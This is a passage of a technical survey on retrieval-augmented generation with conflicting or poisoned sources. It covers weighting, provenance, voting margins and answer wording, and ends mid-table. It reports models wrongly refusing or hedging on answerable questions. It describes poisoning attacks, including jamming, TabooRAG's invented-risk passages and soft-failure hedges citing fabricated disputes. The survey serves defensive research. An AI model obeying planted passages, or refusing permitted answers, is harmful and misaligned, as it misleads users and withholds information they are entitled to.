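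The table shows average factuality scores for GPT-4o-mini on four sets of long-answer questions, with 20 passages each. The closed-book average was 75.9.

| Method | Half the passages false | All passages false |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| AstuteRAG | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| TrustRAG | 57.9 | 39.6 |
| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |

Even when half the passages were sound, MIRAGE was the only one of these methods to beat the closed-book answer. When all the passages were false, its check blocked them, so its score was essentially a closed-book score. Falling back on the model's memory suits questions about well-known people, but on a question about last week's news or a company's internal files, it would replace bad evidence with a guess.

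The test also made false claims easier to find than a determined attacker would. The model that rewrote the passages altered them one at a time, so their errors often conflicted. If each false passage is wrong in a different way, half the passages can be false without forming a rival majority. An attacker would repeat one falsehood, and Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their method may rate coordinated claims as trustworthy. Requiring sources from several domains helps against one bad site but not against someone who posts on several platforms.

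### Rank, signatures and reputation

If some sources deserve more trust, the program can count their votes more heavily. Without different weights, a complicated method can give the same result as a simple vote. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) tested a version of ArgRAG, which arranges passages in a graph of supporting and opposing arguments. With equal weights and a fixed list of answers, this version gave the same result as choosing the answer with the most votes.

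Under the assumptions of the earlier six-to-two calculation, a source that is right with probability a should have weight log(a/(1 − a)). A source that is right 70% of the time has weight 0.85, and one that is right 95% of the time has weight 2.94. The 95% source outweighs three 70% sources combined (2.54) but not four (3.39).

Weights also make some sources more valuable to an attacker. Suppose the 95% source and two ordinary ones support A, and three ordinary sources support B. A leads 4.64 to 2.54 by weight. Without the 95% source, which the attacker may control, A trails 1.69 to 2.54. For weighted votes, the margin test must therefore compare the lead with the combined weight of the k' heaviest passages supporting the leader. Here the lead is 2.10 and the heaviest passage has a weight of 2.94, so the test fails even for k' = 1.

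The easiest way to weight sources is by search rank. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation, which makes the top places hard to capture. That is plausible for popular queries, but anyone can rank first in a data void. Rank may also measure only how well a text matches the question. Because Google's result snippets were often cut off, Shen and colleagues reordered them with a model that scores relevance, and they chose the ranks of the planted passages. Their experiments show what happens if low ranks are easier to capture, but don't test whether they are.

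Provenance, or proof of where a document came from, is harder to fake. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes that government agencies sign documents cryptographically before adding them to a collection. Each source also gets a trust level, such as 1.0 for laws and regulations, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned material. The retriever multiplies a passage's similarity to the question by its trust level. A planted comment with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.29, while an agency page with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.56, so an attacker can't close the gap by rewording the comment.

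A signature proves who published a document, not that it is true. In Patil's tests, signature checks alone blocked outsiders, but attacks by insiders with valid keys succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, the same as with no defence. Adding checks for contradictions and missing corroboration brought this to zero, but insiders who edited existing documents still succeeded 17.5% of the time. The evidence is thin, since the collection had only 500 passages and Patil simulated both the signatures and the competing defences. The basic idea still seems sound for a company that controls its own documents, but it offers much less on the open web, where most pages aren't signed this way.

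A source's reputation comes from its record. RA-RAG, as Shen and colleagues describe it, estimates each source's reliability in advance and then takes a weighted vote, though nobody has shown that it resists attacks. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports that credibility scores derived from data were 7.1% more accurate than hand-written rules at picking the right source. But an attacker can run an accurate site for a year and then publish one false page. A single score for the site doesn't reveal the change, and a good record on sports results is weak evidence that a site's medical advice is reliable.

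### Copied and coordinated sources

Copied passages distort a vote, as they did in the six-to-two example. Weighting sources by reputation doesn't correct for this, because copies of a reliable article share its good record and repeat any mistake it contains.

Researchers in truth discovery, who work out which of several conflicting databases to believe, have long looked for copying by comparing mistakes. Two good sources often agree because both are right, but independent sources are less likely to make the same mistake because there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose each source is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among ten wrong answers. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer 0.9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1). If one copies the other, they give the same wrong answer 30% of the time, so a shared mistake is 33 times as likely under copying. A shared correct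 answer is only 1.4 times as likely, so about ten shared correct answers provide as much evidence of copying as one shared mistake.

This method needs a history of answers from each source and some idea of which were wrong. Truth-discovery programs often start from the majority answers, use them to estimate how reliable each source is and which sources copy others, and recalculate the answers. If coordinated sources hold the majority at the start, the program may rate them as reliable. New accounts have no history, so there are no past mistakes to compare.

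A simpler precaution is to group related passages before counting and give each group one vote. Passages can be grouped if they have nearly identical wording, the same owner or a credit to the same news agency. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) studies this step by keeping the content fixed while splitting or merging the groups. The paper assumes that someone has already labelled which records depend on one another, which is difficult when an attacker rewrites each copy.

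Grouping can also merge sources that are independent. If two newspapers checked the same story separately, counting them as one loses real confirmation. Under the penalties set earlier, this would produce more hedges and refusals, which are usually the less harmful mistake in medicine but not in a quiz.

### Whether models weigh credibility

A simpler option is to label each passage with its source and let the model do the weighing. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gives some support for this. In experiments with invented facts, models preferred more credible sources, even when they had the option of not answering. But repeating a claim could reverse the preference, and instructions in the prompt didn't fix this well enough. Fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility worked better. Removing duplicates is easier and, as the paper points out, would also have worked in such a simple setting.

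Asking the model to rate its sources may add little. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judged how trustworthy each document was before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. This is one model on one dataset, but the result doesn't suggest that a model's own ratings can replace weights set outside the model.

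*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) offers a way to measure how far a model follows one source against the rest. The model sees several numerical estimates and gives its own. The measure is

(model's estimate − average of the other sources)/(chosen source's estimate − average of the other sources).

If the other sources average 100, the chosen source gives 200 and the model answers 150, the result is 0.5, because the answer is halfway between the average and the chosen source. A designer could keep the sources' numbers fixed while changing the chosen source's label or repeating its claim. If repetition changes the result more than the label does, the program should weight the sources itself instead of leaving this to the model.

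A false label could still mislead a model that responds strongly to credibility. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how models use credibility cues, warns that people could exploit this sensitivity with misleading descriptions of sources. Source labels should therefore come from the system's own records, never from the passage text.

### When the lone dissenter is right

All these methods favour agreement, so they can fail when a fact changes. On the day a company replaces its chief executive, one page may have the new name while nine still have the old one. The new page looks like a planted passage, and attackers exploit this resemblance. According to Tan and colleagues, the CorruptRAG attack labels the correct answer as outdated and presents a false one as the latest.

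RADAR deals with this by storing its previous answer. It begins much as ReliabilityRAG does, with isolated answers and an NLI model. It then gives each passage a score for keeping it, based on rank and agreement with the others, and a score for dropping it, based on contradictions with well-supported answers. It divides the passages into kept and dropped so that the total penalty, which includes a penalty for separating passages that agree, is as low as possible. This is a minimum-cut problem, which a computer can solve exactly without checking every set.

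The previous answer joins the graph as an extra item. RADAR updates its belief in that answer with

πL/(πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)),

where π is the answer's average support in the last search and L is its average support in the new one. Suppose π is 0.9 and each passage either fully supports the old name or doesn't support it at all. If nine of ten new passages still have the old name, the belief is 0.99. If four do, it is 0.86, and if only one does, it is 0.50. The cut also takes account of contradictions and of links to the new passages, so the old answer can lose before its belief falls that far.

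So RADAR doesn't recognize the lone correct page on the first day, and its answer stays out of date until more pages agree. After each search it replaces π with the current answer's support, so years of agreement can't prevent a change indefinitely. But if an attack succeeds once, the false answer is carried into the next search, where new evidence has to outweigh it.

Chen and colleagues tested RADAR on 500 questions whose answers change over time, using a DeepSeek model and 50 search results per question. They gave the other methods a history by adding all earlier search results to the new ones. The table shows performance with planted false facts.

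| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, planted passage first | Attack success, planted passage first | Accuracy, planted passage last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 70.8% | 25.7% | 53.2% | 30.8% |
| AstuteRAG | 73.5% | 47.9% | 16.6% | 57.8% |
| InstructRAG | 73.4% | 53.5% | 24.5% | 55.9% |
| RobustRAG | 67.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 66.9% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70.6% | 53.9% | 27.5% | 67.9% |
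| RADAR | 74.0% | 63.6% | 17.5% | 70.4% |

RADAR's advantage was largest when the planted passage ranked first, the position ReliabilityRAG gives the most weight. Part of RADAR's lead may come from the test setup, which kept old search results in the other methods' prompts and so filled them with outdated pages. When Chen and colleagues gave InstructRAG only its previous answer as history, it scored 83.1% without an attack, nine points above RADAR. A prompt injection in the top passage cut InstructRAG's score to 57.4%.

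These averages don't show how long RADAR takes to accept a real change, which a designer would most need to know. A trusted source can shorten the wait. If the company's own website has the new name, the system can accept it from that one page, provided the designer chose the site as an authority before the question came up.

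## Wording the answer when sources still disagree

Voting keeps only the answer that most passages support, so it discards other correct answers when a question has several. Suppose someone asks what year Michael Jordan was born. Seven passages about the basketball player give 1963, and three about a computer scientist at Berkeley give 1956. The vote margin of 4 would withstand three planted passages, so a program that relies on it answers "1963". A user who meant the scientist gets the wrong year, even though all ten passages are correct.

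Part of the problem is that the program compares bare answers. An NLI model will probably find a contradiction between "1963" and "1956", but it should not find one between "Michael Jeffrey Jordan, the basketball player, was born in 1963" and "Michael Irwin Jordan, the computer scientist, was born in 1956". If each isolated answer identifies its subject, the program can sort the passages by person and hold a separate vote for each. But a planted passage about an invented third Michael Jordan would then win its vote because no other passage would compete with it. Requiring two passages per person would prevent this, but it would also exclude any real person covered by only one passage.

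### Several right answers and a false one

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a dataset called RAMDocs that mixes ambiguity, false claims and noise. Each of its 500 questions contains a name shared by several people or things and has one to three right answers. Each right answer appears in one to three passages from a web search. The researchers added up to two passages in which they had replaced the correct answer with a false one, and up to two that were irrelevant or of poor quality. The average question has 2.2 right answers and 5.5 passages, of which 3.8 contain a right answer, 0.6 a false one and 1.1 only noise. Counting passages is a poor way to tell which answers are right here, because a right answer may appear in one passage and a false answer in two.

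The proposed method, MADAM-RAG, gives each passage to a separate copy of the model, called an agent. Each agent answers from its passage and explains its answer. Another copy, the aggregator, reads these replies and lists the answers it accepts, with reasons. The agents see this list and the reasons, and can keep or change their answers. The debate lasts up to three rounds but stops early if no agent changes its answer. The aggregator's last list becomes the reply.

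With ten passages, each round takes 11 model calls. A second round is needed to check whether any answers have changed, so a question takes 22 to 33 calls, compared with one for ordinary RAG. The agents can run in parallel within each round, but the rounds have to run one after another.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly by ordinary RAG, AstuteRAG and MADAM-RAG, in that order. FaithEval questions have one right answer and some false passages, while AmbigDocs questions have several right answers and no planted errors. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

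| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 / 37.1 / 43.1 | 54.2 / 46.8 / 58.2 | 32.6 / 31.8 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5 / 44.6 / 57.7 | 41.2 / 39.8 / 52.7 | 20.6 / 20.8 / 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 / 34.0 / 38.5 | 51.5 / 15.0 / 63.0 | 25.0 / 13.0 / 28.0 |

AstuteRAG beat ordinary RAG on FaithEval with every model but did worse on AmbigDocs. MADAM-RAG beat both on all three datasets, but its best score was only 34.4% on RAMDocs, where a system has to keep several right answers while dropping a false one. At that score, it answered nine more of the 500 questions correctly than ordinary RAG did with the same model, a small gain for at least a dozen extra calls per question.

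Under this strict scoring, a reply that finds only two of three right answers gets zero. Counted individually, about 69% of the answers that MADAM-RAG listed with Llama were right. That is a better result, but a list with about three wrong answers in ten is little help to a user who can't check them.

The later rounds added 5.3 points of accuracy on FaithEval but raised that share on RAMDocs only from 67.4% to 68.6%. A designer could therefore keep the agents and the aggregator but stop after one round, which would take 11 calls for ten passages.

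Wang and colleagues also ran two tests with Llama, each using 200 questions. In the first, one passage supported one right answer and up to three supported another. As the imbalance grew, ordinary RAG's score fell by up to 8% because the model tended to leave out the less common answer. MADAM-RAG's score fell less. In the second test, two right answers had one supporting passage each, while a false answer had one to three. The scores of ordinary RAG and AstuteRAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained higher than theirs.

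In the worked example in MADAM-RAG's prompt, one passage says the basketball player Jordan was born in 1963 and another says 1998, so counting passages can't show which is right. The system needs another fact, and the fourth passage provides one by mentioning that he won a college championship in 1982, which rules out 1998. Yet the sample answer in the prompt dismisses that passage as useless and rejects 1998 only because the first passage gives 1963. An example that used the championship would teach the model to look for evidence instead of just choosing one passage over another.

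MADAM-RAG also loses the protection of isolation after the first round, because every agent then reads a summary that a planted passage may have influenced. The false passages in these tests were ordinary texts with an answer replaced. An attacker could instead write a passage designed to persuade the other agents, and MADAM-RAG has no vote to limit its influence on them.

### Matching the reply to the disagreement

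After the system decides which answers to keep, it has to decide how to present them. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories of evidence from an earlier study and gives a form of reply for each. All the examples in the table except the third come from earlier in this discussion.

| What the passages show | Form of the reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
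| No conflict | Give one concise answer | All the passages name the same singer |
| Complementary information | Combine the valid details | Tbilisi and Atlanta are both capitals of a Georgia |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | Present each view and explain the disagreement; take a side only if the evidence strongly supports it | Two trials of a treatment had different results |
| Outdated information | Give the newer, verified information and point out what is out of date | One page names a former chief executive |
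| Misinformation | Correct the false claim and briefly explain why it is wrong | A passage names Anne Archer as the singer instead of Tami Lynn |

Mishra and colleagues argue against refusing whenever sources disagree, because the system can often still give a suitably limited answer. In their benchmark of 736 questions, refusal is the correct reply for 13 of the 109 questions with conflicting opinions, but for 57 of the 211 with no conflict. The researchers chose the mix, so these shares don't show how often each case occurs in practice, but they do illustrate that passages can agree and still not contain the answer.

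The researchers fine-tuned four open models on roughly 900 examples. Before replying, the model writes whether each passage supports an answer and then names the category of evidence. The table shows how often the models refused before and after training. In both cases, a detailed prompt explained these rules.

| Model | Refused when the passages were insufficient, before → after | Refused answerable web questions, before → after |
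|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3% → 96.1% | 29.5% → 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24.2% → 100% | 2.0% → 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4% → 98.4% | 13.4% → 2.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.2% → 100% | 2.2% → 8.3% |

These results may overstate the benefit of the training. All 128 questions that called for a refusal came from one published resource, which also supplied refusal examples for training. Their passages kept that resource's format for web addresses, so a model could have learned to refuse when it saw the format. That can't be the whole explanation, because on answerable questions the trained models mostly refused when few passages supported an answer.

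Training without written reasoning also produced much of the improvement. With a short prompt, Llama refused 93% of the questions with insufficient evidence when trained to produce only the final reply, and 99% when trained to write its reasoning as well. The reasoning mattered more for false refusals, which fell from 8.6% to 2.8% of answerable questions, but it made the average output about ten times as long.

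There is less evidence that training improved the form of the replies. A panel of three models judged whether each reply followed the rule for its category, and scores rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But the panel agreed only moderately with human reviewers (kappa 0.41). On misinformation, it agreed with them 58% of the time (kappa 0.15). Giving the trained models the correct category raised their scores by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

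The categories are also hard to tell apart. Two reviewers agreed on the category for 83% of the training examples, and a generator facing an attacker will have more trouble, since the attacker can present a false passage as the latest news. A designer can reduce the harm from a wrong category by using wording that is accurate in more than one case. For example, "The company's website names Lee, and a news report from last week names Ortiz" is accurate whether Ortiz is the new chief executive or someone made the report up. "Ortiz has replaced Lee" would be false if the report were made up.

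### Conflict and ignorance

EvidentialRAG uses a number instead of a category to decide whether to answer, hedge or refuse. A small language model reads each passage and gives every candidate answer an evidence score. The total, S, is the sum of these scores plus the number of candidates. The belief in an answer is its score divided by S, and the uncommitted weight, which represents ignorance, is the number of candidates divided by S. For example, if there are two candidates and a passage scores 18 for A and 0 for B, S is 20, the belief in A is 0.9, and the uncommitted weight is 0.1.

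Suppose another passage gives 0.9 to B and also leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The program combines the two passages by multiplying each part of the first passage's weight by each part of the second's.

| | Second passage: 0.9 for B | Second passage: 0.1 uncommitted |
|---|---|---|
| First passage: 0.9 for A | 0.81 conflict | 0.09 for A |
| First passage: 0.1 uncommitted | 0.09 for B | 0.01 uncommitted |

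Dempster's rule, the classical way to combine such beliefs, discards the 0.81 and normalizes the rest, dividing it by 0.19 so that it adds up to 1. This leaves about 0.47 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.05 uncommitted. A and B have equal support, but the uncommitted weight has halved, as if the contradiction had made the evidence more complete. A system that answers whenever this weight is low would pick A or B and present it as settled.

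The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected to normalization with a more extreme case. One doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. They overlap only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Normalization raises that weight to 1, so the rule assigns full certainty to a diagnosis that both doctors considered very unlikely.

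Hossain and colleagues respond by moving part of the conflict, 60% by default, into the uncommitted weight. The two contradictory passages then leave 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.496 uncommitted. The system answers directly if this weight is below 0.35, refuses if it is 0.65 or more, and explains the disagreement in between, as it would here. The earlier pair of nearly irrelevant passages still leaves 0.81 uncommitted and leads to a refusal, so the default setting separates the two cases. Disagreement alone can't cause a refusal at this setting, because conflict can add at most 0.6.

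This doesn't completely remove Zadeh's problem. In the doctors' case, the program would leave 0.6 uncommitted but give 0.4 to the tumour, the only diagnosis that both doctors gave any weight. EvidentialRAG avoids this because its formula always leaves some weight uncommitted for each passage. If each doctor had left even 0.01 uncommitted, taking it from their leading diagnosis, the tumour would get only about 1.5% of the weight divided among the diagnoses.

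On the ambiguous CRAG questions, 45.6% of replies contained false or unsupported content with Dempster's rule, compared with 34.8% at the default setting. Replies properly explained 31.2% of conflicts with Dempster's rule and 51.2% at the default. Moving all the conflict into the uncommitted weight worked about as well as the default, with 35.2% of replies containing false or unsupported content and 49.8% of conflicts properly explained. Transferring some of the conflict therefore helps, but these results don't show that 60% is the best amount. Even at the default, the system failed to properly explain about half the conflicts.

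Other values for the two thresholds may also work better. Raising them to 0.50 and 0.80 cut false or unsupported content to 32.1% and non-definitive replies from 39.2% to 28.4%, while the share of conflicts explained fell only to 48.4%. A designer should therefore set them according to the relative value of an answer, a hedge and a refusal. The method is fairly fast, taking 2.1 seconds per question compared with 1.2 for ordinary RAG, because the small model scores all the passages in one batch.

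The result also depends on the order of the passages, which is a more serious problem. The program combines them one at a time and moves some of the conflict to the uncommitted weight at each step. Suppose three passages each put 0.9 on one answer. In the order A, A, B, they leave 0.54 uncommitted and the system hedges. In the order A, B, A, they leave 0.19 uncommitted and it answers A. Even after nine passages for A, a single final passage for B leaves about 0.54 uncommitted, so one dissenting passage can make the system hedge.

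Multiplying all the weights first and moving the conflict once at the end would make the order of the passages irrelevant. But with the default settings, the system would then hedge no matter where the single B passage came in that order. A designer who wants one dissenting passage to matter less as support for A grows should use the vote margin instead, or give each passage less initial weight.

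ERA, from Shin and colleagues, uses the same multiplication to weight training examples. It makes two estimates of whether the passages contain the answer, one from the model's memory and one from the passages as a whole. If one estimate puts 0.9 on "yes" and the other puts 0.9 on "no", the conflict is again 0.81. ERA then gives the example more weight in training, provided that the estimate based on the passages is fairly certain. It doesn't normalize the conflict away or use it to choose a reply. Two passages that contradict each other needn't raise the score, and the trained model can only answer or reply "I don't know".

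With Llama 3.1 8B, ERA refused 76% of the questions that neither the model's memory nor the passages could answer, compared with 60% for an earlier training method. With Qwen3 8B, it refused fewer of these questions than the earlier method (41% compared with 48%) but correctly answered more of the answerable ones. ERA may be useful for teaching a model when to refuse, but a system that needs to explain a disagreement must use another method to word its hedge.

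### A good hedge and three bad ones

Suppose someone asks how many people died in a factory fire, and the generator has eight passages. A news agency's report from the day of the fire gives 12 deaths, and three other sites repeat it. Reports from the local newspaper and the workers' union a month later give 19, and the newspaper explains that seven of the injured had died in hospital. An anonymous forum post claims that the fire was staged and nobody died. The eighth passage describes the factory's history. A simple vote among the passages would give 12.

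A good reply would be: "The death toll was probably 19, though I didn't find an official count. A news agency reported 12 deaths on the day of the fire, and several sites still give that figure. A month later, the local newspaper and the workers' union both gave 19. According to the newspaper, seven injured people died in hospital after the first report. The coroner's findings would settle the number."

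This gives the user a figure and enough information to judge it. The dates and the hospital deaths explain why the counts differ, and the user knows what to look for next. The reply treats the agency report and its three copies as one source. It also leaves out the unsupported forum post, though a user who asked whether the fire was staged should get a direct reply to that claim.

An answer is too vague if it says, "The number of deaths may vary depending on the source. Some reports suggest 12, while others indicate that it could be higher." This wording suggests that the number of deaths varies, when only the reports differ, and it doesn't tell the user that two sources gave 19. Adding "please consult reliable sources" wouldn't help, because it doesn't tell the user which sources are reliable.

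An answer can also mislead through false balance, as in "Some sources report 12 deaths, others report 19, and others claim that the fire was staged." This describes the sources accurately, but it gives an anonymous post the same standing as the local newspaper. It also lets anyone who can get a passage retrieved put a claim in front of the user.

If one source gives a count of 12 and another gives 19, answering "between 12 and 19" suggests that 15 is possible, though no source gives 15. Ranges suit estimates of an uncertain quantity rather than a choice between two counts, one of which may simply be older.

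Any explanation for the difference has to come from the passages. A language model can easily invent a plausible reason for two figures to differ, such as one count leaving out contractors, which can make an unresolved conflict look settled. If the newspaper hadn't mentioned the hospital deaths, the reply should have given the two dates and stopped there.

A system can produce this kind of hedge without putting all the raw passages back into one prompt. Each isolated call can return a few short fields, such as the answer, the person or event it concerns, the date it applies to and any reason the passage gives for a discrepancy. The program adds each source's name and publication date from its own records, merges copies and decides which answers to keep. The model then writes the reply from those fields alone. A planted passage can still supply a false reason, so the reply should attribute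 reasons as well as figures to their sources. The program can then check that the reply includes every answer it kept and no others.

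## When the attacker wants a refusal or a hedge

So far, this report has treated a refusal as the safe outcome, scoring it 0 points and a wrong answer −4. But an attacker may want a refusal. An AI assistant's reply of "I couldn't find reliable information" is enough for the owner of a restaurant with bad reviews, because it keeps the reviews from the customer. A company whose product failed a safety test might settle for a hedge that makes the result look disputed. These attacks are easier against a system that refuses or hedges more readily.

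The attack success rate doesn't capture these attacks, so studies of forced refusals take questions that the system normally answers and measure how many it stops answering after an attacker plants a passage.

### Jamming

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, gave the first full account of this attack, which they call jamming. The attacker adds one document to the collection to stop the system from answering a particular question. The attacker can edit that document and question the system repeatedly, but can't change other documents and doesn't know which retriever or model the system uses. A program makes small random changes to the text and keeps those that bring the system's replies closer to a refusal.

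The tests used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with five passages per question and six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The retriever returned the planted document for over 97% of the target questions and never for the other questions. Depending on the model and setup, the system stopped answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had answered before. The loss of one honest passage doesn't explain this, because three of the models stopped answering no more than 10% of the questions when given four honest passages instead of five.

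The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain enough information, much like the instruction that worked well on missing evidence in GRAB-RAG. Under attack, the models often gave that reply even though the context still contained four unpoisoned passages. Llama 2 7B, which several safety benchmarks ranked above the other models, was the easiest to jam, but a handful of models is too few to establish a general link between safety rankings and vulnerability to jamming.

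Several defences helped. The planted texts read like gibberish, with an average perplexity of 291 compared with 16 for ordinary passages, so a filter could catch most of them. Rewording the question cut the rate of forced refusals to between 2% and 16%, but it also stopped the system from answering 5% to 14% of questions when there was no attack. Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the forced refusal rate from 66% to 51% for Llama 2 7B and from 39% to 26% for Vicuna 7B. SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, lowered it to between 5% and 20% in a test with 20 questions. A similar defence, StruQ, usually made this attack more successful, although it made attacks that used explicit instructions less successful.

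Planting two or three of these documents worked less well than planting one. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the texts interfered with each other because the program had developed each one separately. An attacker who developed them together might avoid this problem.

### Forced refusals in newer models

Jamming documents developed for one model seldom worked on others. On larger and commercial models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they forced refusals on 0% to 13% of questions. A later method, from *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), plants text that triggers the model's safety guardrails, but it has also proved weak against newer models. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested it in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, it blocked about 70% of Llama 3 8B's answers but only 2% to 6% of GPT-5.2's.

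Their own attack, TabooRAG, does much better on newer models. The planted passage surrounds the subject of a harmless question with invented risks, such as a supposed legal restriction, so that the model refuses to answer under its own safety rules. The passage contains no instructions. The attacker develops the text on other models and never has to query the target. The table shows the share of normally answered questions that GPT-5.2 stopped answering, with one planted passage per question and k = 5.

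| Dataset | Original jamming method | TabooRAG | How often the retriever returned the TabooRAG passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.5% | 76.3% | 82.4% |
| MS MARCO | 19.5% | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| HotpotQA | 25.2% | 94.5% | 100% |

The last two columns are close, so GPT-5.2 must have refused almost every time it saw the passage. GPT-5.2 also wrote the planted texts and judged which replies were refusals. This may have inflated its figures, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro also stopped answering 60% to 64% of the questions.

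The attack mostly still worked when Li and colleagues added to the prompt every passage known to contain the answer. Its success rate rose as k, the number of retrieved passages, increased from 1 to 10, possibly because the planted passage was more likely to be among them. A second check on each refusal lowered the rate on Natural Questions only from 76.3% to 75.9%, because the planted passage also gave the checker a plausible reason to refuse. A filter for planted instructions slightly raised the rate on two of the three datasets, possibly by removing genuine passages and leaving the planted one.

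The model decides both whether the question is safe to answer and what the answer is, and the planted passage affects both decisions. A designer could separate them by judging safety from the question alone, before the model sees any passages. If a question about who sang a song passes that check, a later refusal on safety grounds is suspicious. This approach is untested, and it would miss the rare cases where a passage reveals a real danger.

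### Hedges about invented disputes

An attacker can also get the system to reply at length without answering. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, call this a soft failure. When asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", an attacked system discusses the song but gives no definite answer, citing conflicts between sources that the attacker made up.

With one planted document per question, Llama 2 and Mistral models refused or hedged on about 80% to 98% of the questions they had previously answered. Documents developed on Llama 2 7B had the same effect on GPT-4.1 mini for 67% of questions, on Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and on Claude 3.5 Haiku for 47%. A language model scored how useful each reply was, and four graduate students got similar results when they rated a sample. Raising the number of retrieved documents to ten didn't help, and perplexity was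 almost useless for detecting the planted texts on Natural Questions.

These replies are harder to notice than refusals. A standard refusal classifier flagged almost none of them, and a user would probably assume that the subject really is disputed. They also do more harm than a proper but unnecessary hedge, which still earns 0.4 points under the earlier payoffs if it names the right answer. These replies name no answer, so the user has nothing to check.

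A passage can also deny the correct answer outright. *DenialRAG* (2026) uses such denials to make the system give a wrong answer, but the same text could make a cautious system report that its sources disagree.

### Passages that say no answer exists

A system that refuses because a passage says nobody knows the answer can be correct. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they asked about unknown facts, rested on false assumptions or left out necessary details. A model labelled each retrieved passage by whether it indicated that the question had no answer.

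The table covers the unanswerable questions and gives the range across six models. Refusals here include replies that ask for clarification or express serious doubt.

| Retrieved passages indicating that there was no answer | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 16–20% |
| Some, up to half | 36–57% |
| More than half, but not all | 72–84% |
| All | 89–99% |

The effect may be weaker than it looks, because the researchers didn't choose which passages each question retrieved. Questions that are obviously unanswerable may retrieve more of these passages and also be easier to refuse. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial passages of this kind to the collection for every question, refusals of unanswerable questions rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, falling from 71.4% to 70.9%.

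That small drop is little reassurance about attacks. The researchers suggest that the added passages may have ranked too low for the retriever to return them, and an attacker would work to raise their ranking.

Passages claiming that nobody knows the answer are rare for answerable questions, making up about 5% to 8% of what the models retrieved. Such a passage therefore deserves suspicion when several others agree on an answer. A program shouldn't automatically discard it, though, because it may be the only correct passage when the question has no known answer. Instead, the program can drop passages that don't address the question and count each passage that says nobody knows as one vote for "no known answer".

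### The price of the margin rule

Counting votes from separate readings limits what one passage can do, but a strict counting rule gives the attacker a new target. Suppose the system answers only when the vote margin exceeds k', the number of planted passages it allows for. Let h be the margin by which the true answer leads among the honest passages. An attacker who adds k' votes to the runner-up reduces the margin that the system sees to h − k'. The system then answers only if

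h − k' > k', or h > 2k'.

With ten passages, two of them planted, and two candidates, h must therefore be more than 4. Eight honest votes can't produce a margin of 5, so they must split at least 7 to 1. The table compares this rule with plain plurality voting, which returns the answer with the most votes. In each row, the attacker adds two votes for the false answer.

| Honest votes, true to false | Votes after the attack | Plurality | Answer only if the margin exceeds 2 |
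|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 8 to 2 | Right | Right |
| 7 to 1 | 7 to 3 | Right | Right |
| 6 to 2 | 6 to 4 | Right | Refusal |
| 5 to 3 | 5 to 5 | Tie | Refusal |
| 4 to 4 | 4 to 6 | Wrong | Refusal |
| 3 to 5 | 3 to 7 | Wrong | Wrong |

The stricter rule loses a right answer at 6 to 2, but it avoids an error at 4 to 4 and a coin toss at 5 to 3. It can't help at 3 to 5, where most of the honest passages are wrong. Under the earlier payoffs, plurality scores 1 at 6 to 2, an average of −1.5 at 5 to 3 and −4 at 4 to 4, while refusing scores 0. If an attacker wants errors, the stricter rule is better unless 6-to-2 splits are more than 5.5 times as common as each of the other two.

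An attacker who wants a refusal prefers the stricter rule to plurality. If honest passages favor the right answer 6 to 2, two planted passages can make the count 6 to 4. The stricter rule then refuses, while plurality still gives the right answer. No other way of counting can prevent this, because a 4 to 4 tie among honest passages plus two planted passages for one answer also gives 6 to 4. A system guaranteed never to give an answer that doesn't lead among the honest passages must refuse in both cases, and also when ten honest passages split 6 to 4 without an attack.

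A refusal is easiest to force when few sources answer the question. If four honest passages give the answer and the other four don't address it, two planted votes make the count 4 to 2, and the system refuses even though no honest passage disagreed. At k' = 2, an answer needs at least five honest passages supporting it to be safe from a forced refusal. A hedge does less harm, because at 6 to 4 or 4 to 2 the user still sees the right answer as one of two candidates.

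### One planted passage under different rules

Suppose nine honest passages agree on an answer and a tenth is planted. The planted passage can either give a rival answer or state that the answer is unknown. The table shows what should happen if the model reads the honest passages correctly.

| Rule | The planted passage gives a rival answer | The planted passage claims that nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
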